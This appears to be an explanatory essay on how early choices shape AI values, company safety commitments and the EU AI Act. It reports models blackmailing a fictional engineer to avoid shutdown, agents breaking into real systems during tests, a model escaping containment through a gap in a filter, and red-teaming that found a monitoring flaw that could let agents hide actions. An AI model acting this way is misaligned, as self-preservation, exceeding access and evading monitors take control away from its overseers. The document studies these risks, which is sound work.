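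Anthropic had more success. In earlier tests, several companies' models, including Claude, had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer who was about to shut them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained experimental models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, mixed with stories about admirable AIs. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% of runs, although the stories were not about blackmail. The team then trained several versions of a small model with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, and the benefit of the documents lasted until the end of that training. Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

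The two companies' results may differ because their later training rewarded different things. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded the kind of behaviour the documents described, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to problems that had little to do with values. In OpenAI's case, most of the early difference faded.

### When later training disagrees

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied later training that opposes the values taught earlier. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They first trained one model on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When they then gave it cases where the motives conflicted, it followed the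 charter 90% of the time.

They repeated the experiment with 164 of the practice examples, or 2%, changed to favour the cheapest crew. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. But the two versions explained and endorsed the charter about equally in conversation, so a developer who only questioned them would not have noticed the change.

The method of later training mattered too. In another model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when later training gave the model examples to copy, but by only 8 points when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning, even though both motives earned the same reward.

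The task was simple and artificial, and the researchers ran most versions only once. The other 98% of examples in the practice stage fitted both motives, so only the 164 showed which one to follow. The same number of examples might do less damage to a value that the rest of post-training supports. But real post-training is full of accidental hints about what earns a reward, and developers cannot check them all. Geodesic Research, which led the *Alignment Pretraining* work, now accepts that its method is not a complete answer and is looking for early values that can survive long reinforcement learning.

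### The pull of pretraining

Safety training comes late, and further fine-tuning can weaken it even when nobody intends it to. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that this happens because models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity.

Their explanation relies on the fact that a model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it. A model has limited capacity, so when it has to accommodate a little new text, it loses some accuracy on the text it learned before. It loses least overall if it protects the largest collection. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers derive that for any two collections

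size₁ × change in fit₁ ≈ size₂ × change in fit₂

where "fit" means how closely the model's predictions match that collection. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 10 trillion tokens and uses one billion for safety training. A small disturbance would then change the model's fit to the safety data about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises the experiments behind the theory. Models consistently relearned unaligned behaviour more easily than they had learned aligned behaviour. Larger models lost their safety training faster at first and more slowly later. Models also reverted faster after more thorough safety training, as a spring pulls harder the further it is stretched.

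In terms of the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, pretraining sets the target the model returns to, and safety training moves only its current position. This is a reason to intervene in pretraining, because values that run through the pretraining text, the largest collection the model learns from, become part of that target.

However, elasticity theory predicts that the largest dataset will have the most influence, whether or not it came first. The theory treats all the data as if the model had learned it at once, but real training is sequential, and the order evidently matters. Tice and colleagues got nearly the full benefit by adding data late, using less than a tenth of the amount they had spread through pretraining. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, a few late examples outweighed a vastly larger amount of earlier text. Elasticity helps explain why a small amount of safety training is fragile,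 but it doesn't imply that whatever a model learns first will last.

### From one model to the next

So far, the early and later training have involved the same weights. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can also pass from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, and the student named the same animal as its favourite more often than before. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) quotes the reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" from a student whose teacher had been told to love cats.

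The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud's team proved a theorem that helps explain why. If two networks start from the same weights and the teacher then changes slightly, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student in the teacher's direction. The theorem doesn't guarantee this when the networks start from different weights.

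Researchers still disagree about what causes subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that related traits tend to transfer together, and that the student model becomes more specific as training continues. A developer who passes on one trait this way might also pass on related ones.

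Starting the next model from new random weights probably prevents subliminal learning, but an existing model's judgement can still influence its successor's values through the ordinary text it writes. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4 to write training examples of an assistant giving advice about ethical dilemmas, because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to blackmail. Claude then revised each answer to fit Anthropic's principles. The model trained on the revised answers misbehaved in about 1% of tests, compared with 19% when the answers were left unrevised.

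Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character the company wants its main models to have, outlasts any one model. According to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, it is 20,000 words long, and the company uses it both when Claude learns from examples and during reinforcement learning. Other developers may copy it without asking. But a company can also rewrite its constitution, and Anthropic has kept the practice of having one while changing its contents. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) notes that an earlier version concentrated on explicit principles and guardrails, while the new one calls for judgement in each situation.

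In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) consider the objection that competition will erase developers' choices about an AI's character. Customers may prefer AIs that flatter them, armies will want AIs that don't refuse orders, and users can often override a model's character with their own instructions. MacAskill and Davidson accept that these pressures narrow the options. But they argue that companies with quite different cultures survive in the same market, and that competition has little effect on behaviour customers rarely see, such as what an AI does during an attempted coup.

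MacAskill and Davidson also suggest several ways an early choice could reinforce itself. People used to AIs with ethical commitments might be horrified by one that helps with anything legal, while people used to obedient tools might find a refusal absurd. Companies would then build what their customers expect, and legislators might write those expectations into law. An early choice could also last because employees resist giving up familiar methods and because each generation of AIs helps develop the next. These mechanisms are plausible, but MacAskill and Davidson don't measure how long any of them would preserve a value.

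### Do capable models develop the same preferences?

Early choices would matter less if all sufficiently capable models ended up with the same preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked many language models to choose between two outcomes at a time. More capable models chose more consistently, as if ranking all the outcomes on one scale, and their rankings were more similar to one another.

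Critics doubt that such answers reveal stable values. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2025 that models' stated preferences can change with the format of the question, and a forced choice can make indifference look like a preference. Even if the preferences are real, different companies' models could have similar ones because of shared training text, as with other similarities between them. Mazeika's team also changed a model's preferences by fine-tuning it to agree with a simulated citizens' assembly, so developers have some control over the convergence the team found.

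The older argument of instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on training data, is that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same things, because an agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it has resources, stays in operation and keeps the same goal. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out how this supports the fear of human extinction: companies have economic reasons to build AI that pursues goals, goals that are good for people are hard to specify, and most other goals would bring an AI into conflict with people. If so, an early intervention could change an AI's final goals without making it any less dangerous.

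The argument is strongest for an agent that cares about the distant future and accepts few limits on how it pursues its goals. An AI that wants only to finish today's task, or that also cares about keeping rules, has much less to gain from seizing power. We also can't infer which goals training will produce from a claim about most *possible* goals. But companies want AIs that can carry out long and difficult projects, and this demand may favour the kind of agent the argument describes.

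The blackmail tests show how hard it is to tell instrumental convergence from imitation. In one transcript, a model with the goal of serving American interests reasoned that "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability", and decided to blackmail the engineer. It seems to have protected itself for the sake of its goal, which would be instrumental convergence. Kutasov and colleagues think it instead imitated the AIs in dramatic stories, because safety training had not covered such situations. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name, and training on stories about good AIs reduced the misbehaviour. Self-preservation in these models therefore depended heavily on their training data. This might not hold for a far more capable agent trained for much longer to achieve difficult goals.

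### Convergent and contingent ruin

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes contingent ruin from convergent ruin. Ruin is contingent if it depends on particular events, such as the wrong organisation being first to build a superintelligence, and convergent if almost all paths lead to it. Suppose developers catch an early system planning to harm people. If ruin is contingent, the discovery might save everyone. In Yudkowsky's convergent version, the developers are still in a race, so they train away the visible signs and continue.

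Yudkowsky thinks ruin can be convergent without being inevitable. In one of his examples, a coalition of countries halts all training runs larger than GPT-4 for six years while a crash programme finds ways to increase human intelligence. If preventing ruin required nothing less than that, he would still call it convergent, because ordinary competence and luck would not prevent it.

One reply is that a convergent outcome can still depend on something people could block, as the evolution of trees depended on vascular plants. Another is that Yudkowsky's prediction fails if progress stops short of extremely powerful AI, if governments effectively ban it, if the AIs' goals are compatible with human survival, or if people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Each of these conditions faces obstacles, though, and competition makes a ban or a voluntary halt harder to achieve.

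Work on AI character mostly concerns the AIs' goals. MacAskill and Davidson argue that developers can reduce the danger without instilling perfect values. A simple aversion to holding power may be easier to teach than a precise vision of a good future. Developers could also aim for several independent safeguards, such as honesty and deference to people, so that no single failure would be fatal. Even an AI with the wrong goals might cooperate if it disliked risk enough. But these traits would have to survive the training that makes an AI better at achieving its goals. That training discourages honesty or deference when they reduce the AI's reward, and values taught early have so far held up worst under that kind of pressure.

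## Company safety commitments under competition

Competition may erase AI companies' early safety commitments, just as later training can erase values that a model learned early. OpenAI and Anthropic both started with unusually strict commitments and have since rewritten them.

The reason to expect such promises to fail is a selection argument. A company that bears a cost its rivals avoid has less to spend on research, so it grows more slowly. In the end either the rivals dominate the industry or the company drops the promise to keep up. Suppose two companies start out the same size, and a safety measure that only one of them adopts lets the other gain on it by a proportion *c* each year. After *t* years, the careful company's share of their combined business is

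share = 1/(1 + (1 + c)^t)

If *c* is 10%, the share falls from 50% to 45% in two years and 28% in ten. If *c* is 2%, the share is still 45% after ten years. Market selection is slow compared with AI development, so a promise is more likely to disappear because managers fear losing ground than because the company has already lost ground.

### OpenAI and its nonprofit

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2017 Sam Altman, co-founder and now chief executive, said "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* later quoted the remark to oppose the company's restructuring.

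In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would judge whether a rival qualified, and nobody outside the company could enforce the promise.

Computing power cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 the OpenAI nonprofit created a company that could take investment but remained under its control. Returns for the company's investors were capped, at 100 times their money for the first group. According to OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the cap was meant to remove the company's incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophic.

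In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its control of the company to dismiss the CEO, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it couldn't run the company without the staff.

OpenAI then planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring that turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The restructuring also removed the cap on returns. Altman had said that a cap made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not with many companies competing.

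The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under the agreements with the two states, directors must consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security, and a foundation committee can stop a release. At the time of the restructuring, though, almost everyone on the foundation's board also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly overseeing themselves.

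OpenAI's mission has changed less than some headlines suggest. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed the word "safely". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the versions year by year and finds that OpenAI deleted almost the whole text in 2024, leaving only the aim that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The 2018 Charter already stated that mission, so OpenAI cut the qualifications from one document but kept its existing goal.

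The promise to assist a rival has fared worse. Altman (2026) omits it from the five principles in *Our principles*, and Euronews (2026) concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside, though OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June. Altman expects periods when OpenAI must work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further", but he does not commit to any condition that would trigger this cooperation.

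Competition may not be the only reason for the omission. The Charter warned of a race, whereas Altman now stresses the danger of one group controlling AGI. Euronews reports that he wants "no one to have the ring". Someone with that worry would hesitate to put OpenAI's resources behind a single leading project. The new view also suits a company that wants to keep competing.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

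Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined AI Safety Levels, which linked dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, to the safeguards a model with those capabilities would need. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

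The policy led Anthropic to apply the third level's safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because the company couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold for biological weapons. But eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer required the company to stop some employees with access to the relevant systems from stealing the weights.

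Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the promise to pause, 29 months after Anthropic made it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the new version the policy's most significant update yet. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026) quotes Anthropic's new argument that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe". Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders judge both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

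Other parts of the policy became stricter. AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026) lists public roadmaps for safety and a risk report every three to six months among the replacements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also sets rules for outside review of those reports. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed a section of the first report, then published an updated review in anticipation of changes to the report. By July, the policy had reached version 3.4 and still had the same main parts.

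| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Cap on investors' returns | Promise to pause whatever rivals do |
| Weakened | Promise to assist a leading rival, missing from the 2026 principles | Protection against theft of weights by insiders |
| Kept | The nonprofit's power to appoint and remove directors | A public policy on catastrophic risks |
| Strengthened | Monitoring and containment during training | Regular risk reports and outside review |

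### Competition or an unworkable rule

Companies revise safety rules because of competition, but also because some rules turn out not to work, and Anthropic gave both reasons. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic (2026) also described practical problems when it announced the new version of its safety policy. Tests could show that a model knew a lot of biology, but not whether it would help someone build a weapon, so it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. The strongest security in the old plan was probably impossible for any company to achieve without a government's help.

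We can separate the two kinds of reason by asking what Anthropic would have done without rivals. The tests would have been just as ambiguous, so replacing fixed thresholds with written risk assessments looks like a fix for a poor rule. But without rivals, Anthropic could have paused whenever the tests left it unsure, and it would have had no reason to make a pause depend on being ahead in a race. Competition therefore explains why it dropped the unconditional promise, even if Anthropic is right that pausing alone would do more harm than good.

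Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, but it hoped then that other companies would adopt policies like its own and that governments would turn them into law. By 2026, it had less reason to expect this.

People also disagree about how firm the promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes an admission that Anthropic had let people think it was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. A critic replies that employees had said exactly this in more than a dozen conversations. Unlike Ulysses, though, Anthropic could always release itself by amending its policy.

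Breaking one promise may also weaken others. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some observers now consider every AI company's safety commitments worthless. If customers, staff and regulators come to agree, companies will gain less by making such commitments and lose less by breaking them.

### How commitments spread

An early commitment can last even after the company that made it becomes less enthusiastic, if other companies have copied it. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic published a similar policy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set. OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress toward these commitments before the next summit, in Paris. Three companies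 had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, and twelve had by the end of 2025.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies' safety frameworks share many features, including conditions for halting development. Imitation explains only part of this, because governments had asked all the signatories for the same thing.

When companies tie their safety standards together, an improvement at one can raise the others, but the least careful company can also lower the standards of the rest. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's policy has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do.

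Access for outside evaluators spread faster than the frameworks had. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for a pilot study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions.

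On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. About a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

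METR had been working with both companies for months, so it may have carried the practice from one to the other. The arrangements are voluntary and too recent for anyone to know whether they would last after a damaging report.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. The first stop came after its agents attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. The second came after OpenAI concluded on 7 August that its forthcoming Astra models might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. OpenAI had written this rule before it had such a model, and the rule helped to slow the company down.

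In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Staff were to pause any activity that triggered a serious alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

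A month later that procedure failed. On 20 September a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

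On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had paused training, evaluation and software tool use for its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. Work resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the escape, with no internet access during training. OpenAI also delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

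These pauses are evidence against a simple version of the selection argument, because OpenAI paused even though it was already behind. Liu (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth. OpenAI later said that pausing had hurt it competitively.

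But the pauses were short, followed embarrassing incidents, and did not affect the products that earn money. ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for programmers kept running throughout (Beijing Business Today, 2026). Liu also mentions commenters who suspected that a company might call a pause a safety measure when a training run was going badly, which outsiders cannot easily check. The pauses show that a leading company can stop part of its research for a week or two, but they are little evidence of whether one would stop for six months while a rival caught up.

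The changes OpenAI made during the pauses may matter more than the lost days. A two-week delay soon stops being noticeable, whereas the extra monitoring continues for as long as the company will fund it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and proposes that developers be required to document their safety arguments before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company expects to "hit pause" again.

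Anthropic's conduct suggests an even weaker link between promises and behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August the company argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that had led OpenAI to pause. Yet it had to disclose that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. Beijing Business Today reports that the company then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training, months after giving up its general promise to pause.

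### When governments penalise restraint

A company's restraint can also damage its relationship with its government. Anthropic asked the US Department of Defense for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep a supplier's products out of military systems. Within days, OpenAI reached an agreement with the department that OpenAI said contained similar limits.

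The courts have split. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. That reasoning could apply to any developer that keeps some control over how the military uses its models. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

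Anthropic kept its limits despite a much more direct penalty than the one that ended the promise to pause. Perhaps this is because a company that refuses two uses of a finished product loses some contracts, while halting training could make it lose its place among the leaders.

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and a joint slowdown by AI companies could look like such an agreement. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September Altman told staff OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had also called for a slowdown and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks.

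On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, since saying similar things in public is not usually enough. But even a weak case can make lawyers cautious about what competitors discuss. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to issue guidance.

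### Where selection is weak

The selection argument is strongest for an industry with many similar firms, where small differences in cost decide which ones survive. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, and they differ in much more than their spending on safety. One unusually good model can outweigh years of slightly higher costs, just as chance can outweigh a small difference in fitness in a small population of organisms. An agreement on shared limits would also need only a few companies to sign, if the law allowed it.

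Safety commitments also have benefits that offset some of their disadvantages. During the dispute with the Pentagon, Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Businesses may prefer a supplier whose agents don't break into other people's systems. Commitments may also help a company keep skilled researchers, who are scarce and can leave. Siddiqui lists resignations among the pressures behind OpenAI's talk of slowing down. By the middle of 2026 Anthropic, which had made safety part of its reputation, was earning more than OpenAI. That doesn't show that caution raises earnings, because Anthropic also had products that businesses wanted, but any disadvantage from caution was too small to prevent that growth.

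These rewards depend on what customers and employees can see. They give companies a reason to build models that behave well in public, but little reason to take precautions inside a training cluster, where a company can skip them to save money without anyone noticing. Embedded evaluators could make some of those precautions visible.

A rule that applies to every competitor removes the disadvantage a company faces when it acts alone. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose that all leading developers should have to prove their safeguards at each new level of capability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that they don't specify the first level or what would count as passing. Governments have begun to write such rules, and in May OpenAI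 published a separate framework to show how its practices fit the requirements of California and the European Union.

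## The European Union's AI Act

Companies cannot rewrite a law as OpenAI and Anthropic could rewrite their own safety commitments. The European Union (EU) adopted the first comprehensive law on AI, the AI Act, in 2024. Drafters began work on it before general-purpose chatbots existed, and legislators have since amended it, so its history is a test of how well an early law keeps its original form.

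### A proposal written before ChatGPT

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, had to meet strict requirements for testing and data. For some other uses, the only requirement was to tell people that AI was involved. Most uses, such as spam filters, had no new requirements.

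This scheme had no category for a model that people can use for almost anything. The 108-page proposal contained the word "chatbot" once, according to Reuters' *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* (2023). In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) recalls that his employer, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, pointed out the gap in August 2021. Slovenia, then chairing the meetings of EU governments, suggested separate treatment for general-purpose AI that November. By December 2022 the governments had agreed on some duties for providers of general-purpose AI.

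ChatGPT had appeared a few days earlier. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) says that ChatGPT's release surprised policymakers, while Uuk says it only made a known problem impossible to ignore. Uuk is right that the governments already knew of the problem, but the European Parliament does seem to have been surprised. In February 2023 one of its two lead negotiators, Dragos Tudorache, still said that the law would not cover generative AI in depth. In April he and a small group of colleagues wrote rules for it in eleven days.

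Companies lobbied hard against these rules. In November 2023 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory concluded in *Byte by byte* that they had largely succeeded, but the following month negotiators agreed on duties for general-purpose models after all. Parliament passed the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial intelligence act*), and it entered into force on 1 August.

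The final law therefore has a second set of rules alongside the original one. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and summarise its training data, and most must also document the model. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, report serious incidents and protect them against attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

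### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, is the first formal set of amendments to the Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

| | Proposal, 2021 | Act, 2024 | After the Omnibus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Four | Four | Four |
| Banned uses | Short list | Longer list | Two more bans |
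| General-purpose models | No duties | Duties for all, more for the most capable | Duties kept |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Strict duties | Duties start in August 2026 | Duties start in December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Strict duties | Duties start in August 2027 | Duties start in August 2028 |
| EU office for AI | None | AI Office | AI Office with wider powers |

The Omnibus also reduced the scope and burden of the rules. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrows the definition of a "safety component", so fewer products count as high-risk. Employers must now support their staff in learning about AI, rather than ensure that they understand it well enough. Machinery now falls under a separate law, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028. Medium-sized companies get some of the exemptions that small ones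 already had.

The two new bans cover AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, often called "nudification" apps, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Legislators added them after a scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. The bans apply to tools built for these purposes and to general tools whose providers could foresee such use and did not take reasonable precautions. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that they took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). It is too soon to judge the nudification ban, but the sites' continued availability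 shows that it needs active enforcement.

The risk levels, the bans, the duties for general-purpose models and the AI Office have lasted, while the law's dates, scope and burden have changed. When the rules no longer fitted in 2023 and 2026, legislators amended them but kept the basic design. The AI Office now has more than 125 employees, who have the expertise to keep the law going and an interest in doing so. But the high-risk duties are not yet in effect, and nobody knows whether they will withstand opposition once companies have to pay to comply.

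### How a delay can become an exemption

Postponing the high-risk duties by 16 months can have a lasting effect, because the duties do not apply to systems already on the market when they take effect, unless the provider later makes significant changes to the design. In Soares (2026), *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gives the example of hiring software. If a company starts selling it before 2 December 2027 and never substantially alters it, the software may stay outside the rules indefinitely, and the company can keep selling new copies.

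Critics therefore expect companies to hurry risky products onto the market. How long the exemption lasts in practice will depend on what counts as a significant change, since developers update most AI software often. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

### Who pressed for the delay

Poland suggested a pause in June 2025, and the Czech Republic wanted at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. In July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens, Philips and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year "clock-stop", as Kroet (2025) reported in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*. They argued that complex rules put Europe's ability to compete at risk. The Commission refused at first but proposed a delay that November.

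American companies and the Trump administration also objected to the Act. The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025) reports that EU officials feared provoking the president into a trade war or into cutting off intelligence and weapons for Ukraine. The Commission denied that the United States had any say in its plans. Its official reason for them was that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late and many countries had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules.

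Opponents of a delay agreed that the standards were late but did not think this justified one. Laura Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the problem "foreseeable and avoidable" in Besliu (2025), *What’s Driving the EU’s AI Act Shake-Up?*. The Dutch government preferred clearer guidance to later deadlines, and more than 120 civil society groups asked the Commission to halt the whole plan.

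The companies' July letter also asked for a pause in the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to start that August. Those duties started on time, three weeks after the release of a code of practice explaining how to meet them. Legislators postponed the rules that lacked standards, which supports the official explanation that the standards were late. But late standards don't explain the exemptions for medium-sized companies or the weaker duty to train staff. Those changes fit the complaints about cost and competition. The AI amendments were also one of ten packages in which the Commission set out to simplify EU law, in areas from farming to chemicals.

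### The Brussels effect

The Commission also hoped to influence AI outside Europe. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect", in which companies around the world follow EU rules even when no other government has adopted them. Bradford gave five conditions for this effect. The EU market must be too large to abandon, its regulators must be able to enforce the rules, and the rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. The rules must also cover something that cannot easily move away, such as sales to consumers. Finally, making one version of a product for the whole world must be cheaper for a company than making a separate one for Europe.

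*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) distinguishes this de facto effect on companies from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws.

Whether it is cheaper to offer one version worldwide than a separate one for Europe depends on the rule. Training a leading model costs so much that no company would want to train a second one for Europe, so any safety testing the Act brings about also benefits users elsewhere. But a company can easily turn a feature or filter on in some countries and off in others, or not offer a product in Europe at all. Meta has warned that the EU's approach could cut Europe off from the most advanced services.

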